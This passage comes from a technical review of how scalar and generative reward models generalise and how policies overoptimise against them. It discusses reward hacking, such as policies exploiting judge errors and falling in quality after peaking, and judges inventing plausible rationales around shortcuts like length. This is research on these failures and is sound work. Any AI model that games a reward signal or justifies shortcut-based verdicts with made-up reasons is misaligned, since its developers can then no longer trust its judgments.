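The count of individual verdicts shows that reasoning overturned right verdicts as well as correcting wrong ones. On JudgeBench, where the test produced 700 verdicts per mode, reasoning corrected 180 of the 248 wrong immediate verdicts but overturned 127 of the 452 right ones. On RewardBench, out of 5,970 verdicts, it corrected 671 and overturned 402. Some of these reversals are probably sampling noise. The rest suggest that the reasoning mode makes errors of its own, so a small change in overall accuracy can hide a large change in which pairs the model gets wrong.

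Neither experiment trained a scalar head on the same data, and the main results of both come from public benchmarks rather than held-out pairs from the training sources. They show that reasoning can raise accuracy on new data, but not whether it reduces the gap in accuracy between familiar and new data. Comparing scores across the two papers would not help much, because Wu and colleagues list the 32-billion-parameter RM-R1 model at 79.1% on RM-Bench and Zhu and colleagues list it at 73.1%, a difference about as large as many of the effects under study.

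### Different reasoning at similar length

If extra computation explained the benefit of reasoning, the content of a rationale would matter less than its length. In *Beyond Length Scaling*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied the content while keeping the length similar. They trained versions of Qwen3-8B-Base, each using one of four rationale styles, first on 9,000 examples with rationales and then on 21,000 examples with GRPO.

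The ordinary style is an unstructured rationale. Zhang and colleagues created the breadth style by sampling several rationales for the same pair, merging them and removing repetitions to produce a wide list of criteria such as accuracy, tone and clarity. A depth-style rationale starts with a solution to the user's problem, followed by an assessment of the responses against that solution on a few criteria. The mixed style uses breadth for training pairs about subjective preferences and depth for those about correctness. The table gives average accuracy over five public benchmarks, split into preference and correctness tasks.

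| Style | Preference, after imitation | Correctness, after imitation | Preference, after GRPO | Correctness, after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.2 | 72.2 | 68.9 | 76.4 |
| Breadth | 69.3 | 70.2 | 71.0 | 71.5 |
| Depth | 65.9 | 72.8 | 71.0 | 77.7 |
| Mixed | 70.0 | 73.5 | 72.6 | 78.7 |

The breadth model wrote an average of 824 tokens per judgment and the depth model 702, yet after GRPO the depth model was 6.2 points more accurate on correctness, so writing more clearly wasn't enough to make judgments more accurate. Solving the problem first gives the judge a solution to check the responses against, whereas a longer list of criteria may only add more reasons to rate a wrong answer highly.

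Zhang and colleagues conclude that breadth works better for preference tasks and depth for correctness tasks. The evidence for the preference claim is weaker, because breadth led by 3.4 points on those tasks after imitation, but the two styles tied at 71.0% after GRPO. The mixed model did best on both kinds of task. After imitation, it used the style intended for the task 73% of the time. This rose to 95% after GRPO, which rewarded only the verdict, so the labels alone were enough to teach the model when to use each style.

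Reasoning seems to help less with matters of taste than with questions that have a checkable answer. For the ordinary style, GRPO added 4.2 points on correctness and only 0.7 on preferences. The BTPO model led the scalar model by 3.1 to 9.1 points on mathematics and by 1.3 to 4.8 on helpfulness and harmlessness. When it writes a rationale, a model can work out the answer to a mathematics problem from information in the prompt, but it has to learn from a group of readers' choices how much they value wit over clarity.

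This tendency has exceptions. For example, Raychev and colleagues' reasoning models did better than answer-only ones on relabelled story pairs from LitBench. The experiment comparing breadth and depth has no answer-only arm, so it shows which kind of reasoning works better on matters of taste, but not whether reasoning works better than answering immediately.

### Correct verdicts for the wrong reasons

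Accuracy measures whether a verdict is right, but not whether the stated reason is good. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a user asks which of several chemical reactions is most likely. The first response picks the right reaction, while the second analyses more of the options but picks a wrong one. The breadth model chose the second response, giving as its reason that the response covered every option. The depth model worked out the answer and chose the first.

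If the longer response had been the correct one, the breadth model could have written the same rationale and received full reward. This is overfitting to a shortcut, and in-distribution accuracy can't reveal it. A scalar model can have the same fault, but a reasoning model also writes a plausible explanation, which makes the fault harder to notice.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *RIGHTDIFF* that when training rewards only the verdict, a model learns that features such as length or formatting predict the label, then invents plausible criteria to justify using them. They call this problem rationale drift, and their method also rewards the reasons.

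A large teacher, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, first writes reference judgments for the training pairs. It lists the differences between two responses and marks each as material or immaterial. Differences in length or formatting count as immaterial unless the user asked for a specific length or format. The teacher then turns the material differences into criteria without access to the full responses, applies the criteria and gives a verdict. It is not given the label, which is used only to discard judgments with the wrong verdict. This avoids the situation in Mahan and colleagues' experiment, where the writer was told which response to defend.

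The smaller reward model learns to imitate these judgments and then trains with GRPO. A separate model compares its stated differences and criteria with the teacher's, and the reward is

reward = (1 if the verdict is correct, otherwise 0) × (sum of match scores / number of reference items)

If the reference has three items and the model's claims match them with scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, a correct verdict scores 0.5. Each claim can match only one reference item, and claims beyond the number of reference items don't count, so vague statements and long lists don't raise the score.

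In the earlier hypothetical example, rewarding verdicts alone did not favour arguing from correctness over arguing from length. Rewarding the model for matching the teacher's reference reasons would favour correctness, provided that those reasons include correctness. Any gain would come partly from the teacher being a stronger model, and the smaller model will also learn any shortcut the teacher relies on.

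The 8-billion-parameter model scored 86.1% on RewardBench and 76.1% on RM-Bench. Chen and colleagues report that it has a higher average than any open reward model they compared it with, but they left out several stronger ones. The reasoning model of Wu and colleagues, which has the same Qwen3-8B base, scored 91.9% and 88.2%, although its training rewarded only correct verdicts and formatting and didn't check its reasons. The two models differ in training data and method, so this comparison doesn't measure the effect of rewarding reasons.

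A rationale may name the right differences between two responses and still have little influence on the verdict. Researchers could test this by replacing a model's rationale with one that argues for the other response, then letting the model give its verdict. If the verdict rarely changes, it depends on something other than the stated reasons, and better rationales will not make it more reliable on new data.

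## What happens when a policy is trained against each kind of reward model

Developers care about ranking accuracy mainly because they train policies against reward models. The stronger version of the claim predicts less overoptimisation against generative reward models than against scalar ones. The evidence for this is thinner and more mixed than the evidence on accuracy. In one research group's experiments, training against answer-only models produced slightly better policies than training against scalar models. In a separate study of 16 policies, reasoning models ranked stories more accurately than answer-only models but usually produced worse policies, at least according to the study's reference evaluator.

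### How optimisation finds errors that a fixed test set misses

Suppose one in 200 of a policy's responses contains an invented statistic, and a reward model always ranks such a response first. In a test that pairs the policy's responses at random, about 1% of pairs include one, so this error lowers accuracy by at most about a point, which is less than the margin of error on 3,000 pairs. In best-of-n sampling, however, the reward model picks a response with an invented statistic whenever the sample contains one.

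| Responses sampled (n) | KL divergence | Chance that the chosen response is flawed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5% |
| 16 | 1.8 | 8% |
| 64 | 3.2 | 27% |
| 244 | 4.5 | 71% |

Reinforcement learning can go further because it makes the flawed responses more common. It can also lead the policy to write kinds of responses that it almost never wrote before training and that no test set contains.

The design of Gao and colleagues makes such errors measurable by tracking the reference evaluator's score as the policy moves away from its starting point. For best-of-n sampling, the formula already given for this distance follows from the ranks of the responses. Let u be the share of the policy's responses that the reward model ranks below a given one. Choosing the best of n multiplies the probability of that response by n·u^(n−1), and the KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the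 chosen responses:

KL = log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u) = log n − (n − 1)/n

The last step holds because log u averages −1/n for the best of n responses. The result depends on n but not on the reward model, so comparing two reward models at the same n also compares them at the same KL, provided that each ranks responses consistently. Two reinforcement-learning runs of the same length can end at different KLs.

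### Scalar and answer-only models under optimisation

In *GRAM*'s best-of-n experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated up to 244 responses to each of the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval2, and each reward model picked one response per instruction. Two other scalar models then scored the picks. The reference evaluator was trained on AlpacaFarm, a preference dataset with prompts similar to AlpacaEval2's. The proxy was trained on 40,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, which also supplied the reward models' training data.

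In Gao and colleagues' design, the proxy is the reward model that makes the choice. Here it is a separate model, so its score measures how well a choice agrees with the preferences in the training source. The scalar reward models' choices scored well with the proxy and worse with the reference evaluator, which matches their higher in-distribution and lower out-of-distribution accuracy in *GRAM*'s pairwise tests. Part of the high proxy score may arise because a scalar proxy trained on the same source probably shares some of the scalar models' mistakes.

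The reference evaluator's scores declined for the baselines, but not for the full GRAM model, beyond a KL divergence of about 3 (roughly 54 responses). The paper reports this decline for the baselines as a group, including the plain answer-only model. The full model also had extra pre-training and label smoothing, so its robustness can't be attributed to the written verdict.

The problem appeared sooner under PPO. The baselines' reference scores began to fall early in training while their proxy scores kept rising, but both scores rose for the full GRAM model. *GRAM* reports that generative models generally did better than scalar ones.

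In *GRAM-R²*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar PPO experiment with reward models trained on about a million labelled pairs from a wider mix of sources. To train their own model, which adds reasoning, they first trained a helper model on the human explanations in HelpSteer3 to justify a given label. The helper then wrote rationales for the million pairs, and the reward model learned from these. Over three rounds, the reward model labelled 1.5 million new pairs and trained on its own labels, again with rationales from the helper. Finally, it trained directly on the human explanations.

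In both papers, the policy had the same score before training, and GPT-4 compared the trained policies' responses with those of a fixed baseline system. The table gives the win rates, with and without a correction for response length.

| Labelled pairs | Reward model | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| | None (policy before PPO) | 4.6 | 3.1 |
| 400,000 | Scalar, regularised | 5.3 | 4.1 |
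| 400,000 | Answer-only | 6.8 | 5.8 |
| 400,000 | Answer-only, label smoothing | 8.8 | 7.9 |
| 400,000 | Full GRAM | 12.6 | 11.1 |
| 1 million | Scalar | 10.2 | 7.4 |
| 1 million | Answer-only | 11.6 | 10.2 |
| 1 million | GRAM-R² | 15.6 | 13.8 |

The answer-only model beat the scalar model by about 1.4 points in each experiment. With 805 prompts, the margin of error is roughly 2 to 3 points, so neither lead is convincing alone, though both favor the answer-only model. Correcting for length widens the second lead to 2.9 points, as one would expect if the scalar model had rewarded length more. Training data seems to have mattered more than format, because the plain scalar model with a million labels did better than the answer-only model with 400,000.

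The generative models rewarded a response for beating the policy's most probable response, while the scalar models rewarded it for its own score. Comparing a response with the policy's most probable one may itself help reinforcement learning, which could explain a lead of one or two points even if both kinds of model overfit equally.

The reference evaluators raise less doubt because both are scalar models. Any bias they share with the reward models would favour the scalar ones, so it can't explain the generative models' better scores.

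The reasoning in GRAM-R² may have contributed to its lead, but so may the 1.5 million extra pairs and the human explanations. Wang and colleagues credit both the reasoning and the self-training, but they ran no PPO experiment that separates their effects.

They also ran best-of-n tests on problems with known correct answers, so the results didn't depend on trusting an evaluator. On a set of programming problems, the public scalar model Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B picked much worse answers as the number of candidates grew. But their own plain answer-only model also did badly in best-of-n tests, despite beating the scalar model on RM-Bench by 79.2% to 76.0%. They attributed this to "severe overfitting" on the labelled data.

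If they are right, writing the verdict as text does not prevent a reward model from overfitting, even when it improves accuracy on a public benchmark. But some of the answer-only model's trouble may come from the test procedure. The generative model keeps one response as the current best and compares it with each remaining candidate in turn, so a single wrong verdict can discard the best response. A scalar model scores every response once and picks the one with the highest score. Running the generative model's comparisons in several different orders would help show how much this search contributes.

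### Good rankings that make poor rewards

A reward model can also fail to help a policy because converting its judgments into rewards loses information. In *RRC*, Wang and colleagues studied this with the scalar and reasoning models they had trained on HelpSteer3. They fine-tuned the policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 6,000 examples and then trained it with GRPO on 7,500 prompts. GPT-5 compared the policy's AlpacaEval2 responses with those of an older GPT-4 model.

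At 3 billion parameters, the reasoning model was better at ranking responses than the scalar model, but using its verdict probability as the reward produced a policy that was barely better. That policy won 31.4% of comparisons, against 30.5% for the one trained with the scalar model. With a Qwen2.5-7B policy, the gap was somewhat larger, 30.9% against 27.8%, but still within the margin of error for 805 prompts.

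They then kept the same reward models and changed only the conversion. In one version, a response's reward is the number of other responses in its group that it beats. In another, the reward model compares each response with eight fixed responses, called anchors, that the policy produced before reinforcement learning, and the reward is the number of anchors the response beats. Because the anchors don't change, the standard stays the same as the policy improves. The table gives AlpacaEval2 win rates for a policy that reasons before it answers.

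| Reward | 3B reward models | 8B reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar score | 30.5 | 33.2 |
| Verdict probability after a rationale | 31.4 | 35.8 |
| Verdict probability without a rationale | 32.4 | 35.1 |
| Wins within the group | 36.4 | 38.7 |
| Wins within the group, 8 votes per comparison | 37.8 | 40.0 |
| Wins against anchors | 35.8 | 39.4 |
| Wins against anchors, 8 votes per comparison | 37.5 | 41.3 |

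With the 8-billion-parameter model, the best version raised the win rate from 35.8% to 41.3%. Anchors account for 3.6 of these 5.5 points and voting for the rest.

A small example shows what the conversion changes. Suppose the policy writes four responses, the judge ranks them from first to fourth, and the first three beat the reference response. After a rationale, the verdict is nearly certain, so the four probabilities are close to 1, 1, 1 and 0. GRPO then gives the responses these weights:

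| Response | Weight from verdict probabilities | Weight from wins within the group |
|---|---|---|
| First | +0.58 | +1.34 |
| Second | +0.58 | +0.45 |
| Third | +0.58 | −0.45 |
| Fourth | −1.73 | −1.34 |

When the rewards are verdict probabilities, training reinforces the third response as much as the first, although the judge can distinguish them. If all four responses beat the reference, their probabilities might range only from 0.998 to 0.999. GRPO would then divide by their tiny standard deviation, turning this difference, which is mostly noise, into weights of normal size.

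Wang and colleagues measured how often such near-certainty occurs in a generative model that reasons before rating each response individually. Its probabilities were below 0.1 in 42.3% of cases and above 0.9 in 46.0%, leaving 11.7% in between.

Overfitting is a different problem, because it makes a model's preferences wrong on new data. Here the reward model and its training labels stayed the same, and the policy improved when the reward used more of what the model could already distinguish. Extra computation doesn't explain the gain either. At 3 billion parameters, Wang and colleagues gave the probability method as many judgments as the ranking methods. It reached 32.8% with voting and 30.1% with averaged probabilities, while the ranking methods reached 35.8% to 36.4%.

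These results don't show that a generative model makes a better reward model than a scalar one, because the scalar model's scores were never converted into win counts. Doing so would have taken almost no extra work, since the scores already rank the responses in a group. The results also don't measure overoptimisation, because Wang and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 100 steps and kept the one that GPT-4o rated best on validation prompts. A policy that deteriorated late in training would therefore still be represented by its best-rated checkpoint.

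### Better judges that train worse policies

Raychev and colleagues tested whether reasoning improves the policy as well as the judge. They used the story judges they had built from Qwen3, both answer-only and reasoning models, to train Qwen3 policies with online DPO. At each step, the policy writes two stories for the same prompt, the judge compares them in both orders, and the DPO loss makes the preferred story more probable. If the two verdicts conflict, training skips the pair. The method uses verdicts directly, so the saturated probabilities in *RRC* cannot explain the results.

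Training lasted about 460 steps, with an evaluation every 10 steps. The reference evaluator, the 32-billion-parameter answer-only model that had also labelled the judges' training pairs, compared stories from different stages and different policies. Raychev and colleagues summarised its verdicts as Elo ratings, which come from a Bradley-Terry model with a different scale:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(rating of A − rating of B)/400))

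A lead of 100 points therefore means an expected win rate of 64%.

The reasoning judges were more accurate on held-out pairs at every size, but the policy trained against the answer-only judge reached a higher peak in seven of eight matched settings. The table shows that policy's lead in Elo points, first at each policy's peak and then averaged over each policy's five best evaluations.

| Policy size | Judge size | Lead at peak (95% interval) | Lead over five best |
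|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 (−134 to 49) | −19 |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 (43 to 176) | +94 |
| 4B | 0.6B | +41 (−32 to 104) | +24 |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 (104 to 239) | +159 |
| 4B | 4B | +135 (49 to 241) | +141 |
| 4B | 8B | +41 (−67 to 143) | +25 |
| 4B | 14B | +269 (128 to 488) | +193 |
| 8B | 4B | +302 (158 to 573) | +243 |

The average lead at the peak is 126 points, which corresponds to an expected win rate of about 67%. Five of the eight intervals exclude zero. But each policy comes from a single training run, and the intervals reflect only the limited number of comparisons between stories. The settings also overlap. The same two 4-billion-parameter judges appear in half of them, so an unlucky training run for the reasoning judge would affect four results at once.

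Policies trained by reasoning judges also lost more after their peak, ending an average of 130 points below it, compared with 60 for policies trained by answer-only judges. Larger policies peaked sooner. With the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the two smallest policies peaked near the end of training, the 4-billion-parameter policy around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter policy around step 130. With the answer-only judge of the same size, the 8-billion-parameter policy kept improving until step 450. Larger policies may peak sooner because more capable policies find a judge's errors faster, but the experiment doesn't identify those errors.

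Judge size mattered about as much as format. A 4-billion-parameter policy averaged 1488 over the five best evaluations when trained with an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge, slightly better than the 1467 it averaged with a 4-billion-parameter answer-only judge. Increasing judge size from 8 to 14 billion parameters raised the average from 1513 to 1630 for answer-only judges but lowered it from 1488 to 1437 for reasoning judges.

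### When more training makes a worse judge

The clearest case of overoptimisation is in a separate set of ratings that compares trained with untrained judges. Both the policy and the reasoning judge had 4 billion parameters. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating by its own judge rose from 1808 to 1971, while its rating by the reference evaluator fell from 803 to 501. These ratings imply that the judge would prefer the later stories about 72% of the time, while the reference evaluator would prefer the earlier ones about 85% of the time.

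At step 460, this policy rated below one trained with the untrained reasoning judge, which rated 542. That order is unreliable, because ten steps earlier the trained judge's policy had led by 577 to 414. Ratings swing widely between evaluations, but the fall from 803 is much larger than these swings. The policy trained with the untrained judge never rated above 542, so preference training did improve the reasoning judge for a policy stopped at the right time. The policy trained with the trained answer-only judge did better still, peaking at 961, compared with 476 for the policy trained with the untrained version.

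Raychev and colleagues also trained policies with earlier versions of the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. Its accuracy on held-out pairs rose throughout its own GRPO training:

| GRPO steps | Accuracy on held-out pairs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 59.7 |
| 50 | 61.5 |
| 100 | 64.5 |
| 150 | 68.7 |
| 200 | 71.5 |
| 250 | 79.2 |
| 300 | 82.3 |

The version from step 250 was 3.1 points less accurate than the version from step 300 but produced a better policy. These policies trained on 40,000 prompts instead of the 90,000 in the main experiment.

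This looks like overfitting in the broad sense. The last 50 steps improved the judge's accuracy on unseen pairs of human-written stories but made it less useful for judging the policy's stories. A developer who chose a checkpoint by held-out accuracy would have picked the worse one. To confirm that the judge overfitted, researchers would need to measure its accuracy on the policy's stories, using labels from people or an independent evaluator, and do several runs from each checkpoint.

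Accuracy can mislead because it treats random and systematic errors alike. For example, one judge might reverse 20% of its verdicts at random, while another is wrong only 15% of the time, always because it chooses a story with a surprise ending over a better one without. The first judge's errors push the policy in no consistent direction, and comparing each pair in both orders removes many of them, because the judge seldom makes a random error on the same pair twice. The second judge makes the same errors in both orders, and they all push the policy towards surprise endings. After enough training, the first judge could produce the better policy despite being less accurate.

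Raychev and colleagues make a similar point with the gradient of the DPO loss. Let Δ be how much more the policy favours the better story than the reference policy does, measured in log-probability. Reversing the label changes the gradient by

β × (gradient of Δ)

The harm done by a wrong label therefore depends on the pair, so two judges with the same accuracy can train different policies if they err on different pairs. The study did not record these gradients, so it cannot show that this is why the reasoning judges did worse.

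The paper also suggests that the reasoning judges may have learned unreliable arguments because GRPO rewarded only their verdicts, not their rationales. Such arguments could lead to the right label for human-written stories but fail on the stories a policy writes after hundreds of training steps. An answer-only judge has no such arguments to misapply, but it can rely on its own shortcuts. The study did not test this explanation either.

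Differences in how far the policies move from their starting point could also play a part. The main comparison matches policies by training step rather than KL divergence, and a judge that gives consistent verdicts may move the policy further in the same number of steps. In another experiment with an answer-only judge, Raychev and colleagues varied β, the constant in the DPO loss that controls how strongly training keeps the policy near its starting point. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.002 let the policy move further and raised its peak rating from 357 to 1122. No matching experiment used a reasoning judge, so it is unclear whether reasoning judges do worse at the same distance or only at the same number of steps.

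### How much depends on the reference evaluator

All of these ratings come from one evaluator, which resembles the answer-only judges more than the reasoning judges. The evaluator and both kinds of judge belong to the Qwen3 family, but the evaluator, like the answer-only judges, gives its verdict without reasoning and was trained with the same supervised method. It might therefore make the same mistakes as the answer-only judges on unusual stories, which would make the policies trained against those judges look better than they are. This bias would favour the reported result, whereas the corresponding bias in the *GRAM* experiments worked against it.

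The evaluator agreed with readers' votes on 79% of held-out pairs of human-written stories, but it may be less accurate on stories that a policy has optimised. In the setting with a 4-billion-parameter policy and judge, 94% of the stories from the answer-only judge's policy at its peak shared the same opening line. They also repeated lines more often than stories from the reasoning judge's policy. The evaluator sees only two stories for one prompt at a time, so it cannot detect an opening that recurs across prompts. The policy's high rating may partly reflect a formula that the evaluator favours, which would itself be a form of overoptimisation.

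Raychev and colleagues checked two settings with a different judge, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, using 40 prompts from each and the stories from each policy's peak.

| Judge that trained the 4B policy | Answer-only wins expected from the reference ratings | Answer-only wins according to the second judge |
|---|---|---|
| 4B | about 68% | 17 of 40 (42.5%) |
| 14B | about 82% | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |

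In total, the answer-only side won 42 of 80 comparisons, or 52.5%, with a 95% interval of 42% to 63%. Eighty comparisons are too few to decide which side is better, but the answer-only side's advantage was clearly smaller with the second judge than with the reference evaluator. Some shrinkage is normal, because the reference evaluator's scores determined the peaks, and a peak partly reflects luck. The second judge also used written criteria such as coherence and originality, whereas the reference evaluator was trained on votes. The second judge is another Qwen3 model that answers without reasoning, so even a clear result would not have been fully independent.

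The paper also suggests that as a policy's stories become less like the human-written ones, a trained judge may revert to the preferences of the language model it started from. If the reference evaluator and the answer-only judges revert to similar preferences, they will agree with each other without being right. Raychev and colleagues propose comparing the reference evaluator with its untrained version on human-written stories and on stories from early and late in policy training. Growing agreement between the two would support this explanation, though only human readers could establish which stories are better.

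The difference between the policies may come from how the judges were trained rather than from reasoning, the same confound noted for the study's accuracy results. Testing an answer-only judge trained with GRPO would help separate the two effects. The main comparison also covers only creative writing, where a rationale has no correct answer to work out. Reasoning judges might train better policies in mathematics or code.

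The study did not test a scalar reward head, so it cannot show whether either kind of generative model resists overoptimisation better than one. It addresses only the claim's second comparison, between answer-only and reasoning models, and its results contradict the expectation that reasoning makes a judge harder for a policy to exploit.

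## Tests with changed wording, misleading cues and wrong labels

Some researchers change a single feature of the data, such as the wording of the responses, their length or the labels, and measure how a reward model's verdicts change. A new benchmark, by contrast, usually changes the subject, the writers and the difficulty at once. Few of these single-feature experiments include both scalar and generative models. The most direct comparison found almost no difference between the two types after training on chat data, and a modest advantage for the answer-only model on unfamiliar subjects after training on mathematics.

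### The same answers in different words

Razin and colleagues trained scalar and answer-only models on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, using six base models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and three runs of each. For the test, GPT-4.1 paraphrased both responses in every pair or translated them into French or Spanish. The researchers checked 40 of the paraphrases by hand and found that 39 had kept their meaning. They repeated the experiment with 1,000 training pairs from RewardMATH, a dataset of mathematics solutions. Their main finding is that DPO's implicit reward generalizes worse than a reward head to changed wording, but about as well or better to a change of subject.

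The answer-only model is the yes-or-no version from the paper's theoretical analysis. It reads one response at a time, as the scalar model does, so the comparison avoids a confound that *GRAM* did not rule out. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over base models and runs.

| Test pairs | Scalar, chat training | Answer-only, chat training | Scalar, maths training | Answer-only, maths training |
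|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, original | 75.2 | 71.4 | 48.7 | 54.0 |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7 | 66.7 | 46.7 | 53.0 |
| UltraFeedback, French | 64.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 | 55.2 |
| UltraFeedback, Spanish | 66.2 | 67.2 | 48.5 | 54.8 |
| RewardMATH | 59.4 | 56.5 | 97.1 | 97.9 |
| RewardBench, mathematics | 51.3 | 49.7 | 98.8 | 91.8 |
| RewardBench, code | 75.4 | 78.6 | 60.4 | 64.5 |

The chat-trained scalar models had overfitted in the usual sense. After five epochs they ranked more than 99% of their training pairs correctly, but only 75.2% of new pairs from the same source. Their 3.8-point lead over the answer-only models shrank to 2 points on paraphrases and disappeared on translations. The two kinds of model averaged 66.5% and 66.6% over the three rewordings.

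Part of what the scalar models learned from UltraFeedback therefore depended on the original wording. The answer-only models lost less accuracy, but they also started with less, and they were never clearly more accurate than the scalar models. Some of the drop may come from the labels rather than the models, because the labels were given to the original responses. If a response was preferred partly because it was better written, paraphrasing it can remove the reason for the preference.

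The answer-only models' lower score on the original pairs may come from their loss function. Razin and colleagues trained them to answer "Yes" for every preferred response and "No" for every rejected one. When both responses are good, this teaches the model to call a good response bad, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss only trains it to score the preferred response higher. In mathematics, where a solution is either right or wrong, yes-or-no training suits the data better, and the answer-only models matched the scalar ones in distribution.

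After maths training, the answer-only models were 5 to 7 points more accurate on all four versions of UltraFeedback. This fits the claim that they overfit less, since both kinds of model had nearly the same in-distribution accuracy. But the four versions contain the same 200 pairs, so they count as only one result. An accuracy of 55% is also too low to be of much practical use. The experiment didn't include an untrained judge, so it can't rule out that the answer-only models just kept a little more of the ability they had before training.

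The scalar models scored 7 points higher on RewardBench's mathematics pairs. However, Wu and colleagues note that preferred answers there often put the final result in a box, while rejected answers put it under a heading. A model can therefore score well by recognising the format. It is unclear whether the scalar models did this, so their lead is only weak evidence that they judged the mathematics better.

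In a simpler test, Razin and colleagues trained models to prefer short replies that agree with a statement over replies that disagree, then tested them on reworded replies. Scalar and answer-only models both ranked every reworded pair correctly, so the output format made no difference when the meanings were this easy to separate.

### Prompts that ask for a particular style

In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) changed the prompts instead of the responses. For each of 1,097 tasks, they collected four responses in different styles and wrote four prompts, each of which made a different response the best choice. One prompt might ask for a precise legal definition of armed robbery and another for an explanation suited to teenagers. They also paraphrased every prompt twice.

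Each pair of responses appears twice, once with each response preferred, so a model that always favors the same response gets exactly half of these comparisons right. The best scalar model, with 8 billion parameters, reached 70.0%. A Qwen2.5 judge with 7 billion parameters got between 43.8% and 66.8%, depending on how Zhou and Li turned its output into a score. The lowest figure comes from grading each response separately, and ties may explain part of it, since the benchmark counts a tie as an error.

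Zhou and Li also measured how often a model ranks the four responses identically under all three wordings of a prompt. Scalar models tended to be both accurate and consistent, while among generative models, higher accuracy seemed to come with lower consistency. But the generative models they name are general-purpose language models prompted to act as judges, so the result provides little evidence of how preference training affects generative reward models. It is still a reason to test those models with several wordings of the same prompt.

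### Separating style from substance

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) varies the length and formatting of responses independently of their correctness. For most categories, GPT-4o wrote both the correct and the incorrect response, so the writer's style could not indicate which was better. It then produced a short version of each, a detailed version in plain text, and a detailed version with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists.

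In one example, a scalar model gave 4.48 to a correct one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to a copy that wrongly replaced "superposition" with "entanglement". Adding a clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics to the wrong version raised its score to 4.66.

Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt. In the three easy comparisons, the correct response is more elaborate in style. In the three normal ones, the styles match, and in the three hard ones, the incorrect response is more elaborate. A model that always picks the more elaborate response would get every easy comparison right and every hard one wrong. *Patterning in Practice* uses the same contrast to identify a reward model that relies on length or Markdown.

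In 2024, most scalar models scored below 50% on the hard comparisons. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the highest overall score, scored 46.6% on them and only 28.4% on those in mathematics. Generative models have since scored much higher. *ReasonGRM* (2025) lists RM-R1-Qwen-Instruct-32B, a reasoning model, at 70.4%.

The hard score alone doesn't show how much style influences a model, because a model that judges content better will also get more hard comparisons right. A rough way to separate the two is to convert the easy and hard accuracies to log-odds and subtract:

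style effect = log(easy / (1 − easy)) − log(hard / (1 − hard))

A model that ignores style scores zero. The last column below applies this formula to the published accuracies.

| Model | Type | Easy | Normal | Hard | Style effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | scalar | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 2.2 |
| Tulu-v2.5-70B, mixed preferences | scalar | 72.8 | 65.6 | 50.7 | 1.0 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | scalar | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 1.2 |
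| RM-R1-Qwen-Instruct-32B | reasoning | 86.3 | 80.5 | 70.4 | 1.0 |

Style influences the reasoning model less than half as much as it does the 8-billion-parameter scalar model, but about as much as it does the 70-billion-parameter one. The reasoning model's 20-point lead over the larger scalar model on hard comparisons seems to come from judging content better, since it also leads by 15 points when the styles match. An ability to work out answers would produce this pattern. *RM-R1* (2025) calls RM-Bench the most reasoning-intensive of its three benchmarks, and mathematics and code make up half of the RM-Bench average score.

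These models also differ in size, base model, training data and age, so the table can't isolate the effect of output format. Newer scalar models may do better on hard comparisons, but a high score on another benchmark doesn't guarantee that they will. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, a scalar model, scores 95.1% on RewardBench, but *Think Twice* (2025) lists it at 70.9% on RM-Bench overall, compared with 83.9% for a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model.

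In their one comparison on matched training data, Liu and colleagues found that DPO's implicit rewards were 2 to 5 points more accurate on RM-Bench than scalar models with each of four datasets. A reward head therefore appears to have no general advantage on this test, even over DPO's implicit rewards, which handle paraphrases poorly.

A reward model's sensitivity to style also matters for the policy trained with it. Among four scalar models trained on different datasets, those with higher hard accuracy on chat produced policies whose ratings depended less on length and formatting. Answers with no real content can sometimes mislead even judges that write out their reasons.

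### Repairing scalar models

Developers can reduce a scalar model's reliance on shortcuts without making it generative. In their work on rectifying shortcuts, Ye and colleagues treat length, tone and agreement with the user as features that should not affect the reward. If most preferred responses in the training data agree with the user, the model learns to reward agreement and fails on prompts where the better response corrects the user.

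Their method, PRISM, measures these features with simple rules or a language model and changes the loss in two ways:

loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected − λ₁K) + λ₂R

K is close to 1 when the two responses are alike in the listed features and close to 0 when they differ widely. Suppose the score gap is 0.8 and λ₁ is 1. If the responses differ greatly in length, K is about 0 and the loss gradient on the gap has a magnitude of σ(−0.8) = 0.31. If their lengths are similar, K is about 1 and the magnitude is σ(0.2) = 0.55. Training therefore gives more weight to pairs whose labels the shortcut cannot explain. R is the squared correlation between the reward and each feature, summed over the features, so it directly penalises scores that rise with length.

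Ye and colleagues report better accuracy on several out-of-distribution tasks and policies that rely less on shortcuts. But the method needs a list of shortcuts in advance, so it can't correct one that nobody has noticed. R can also penalise a legitimate pattern. If the longer answers in a batch really are better, R still discourages the model from using length.

Other repaired models over-correct in the same way. Multi-objective reward models score several qualities separately and then combine the scores, often with a penalty for verbosity. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) found that existing models of this type do fairly well on RM-Bench's hard comparisons but tend to do badly on the easy and normal ones. For example, if a correct answer leads by 0.3 on usefulness but is penalized 0.4 more for length, the model picks the wrong answer. The scores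 may also fail to measure separate qualities in practice. Liu and colleagues found that Nemotron-340B's correctness scores clearly distinguished right from wrong responses only in the safety category.

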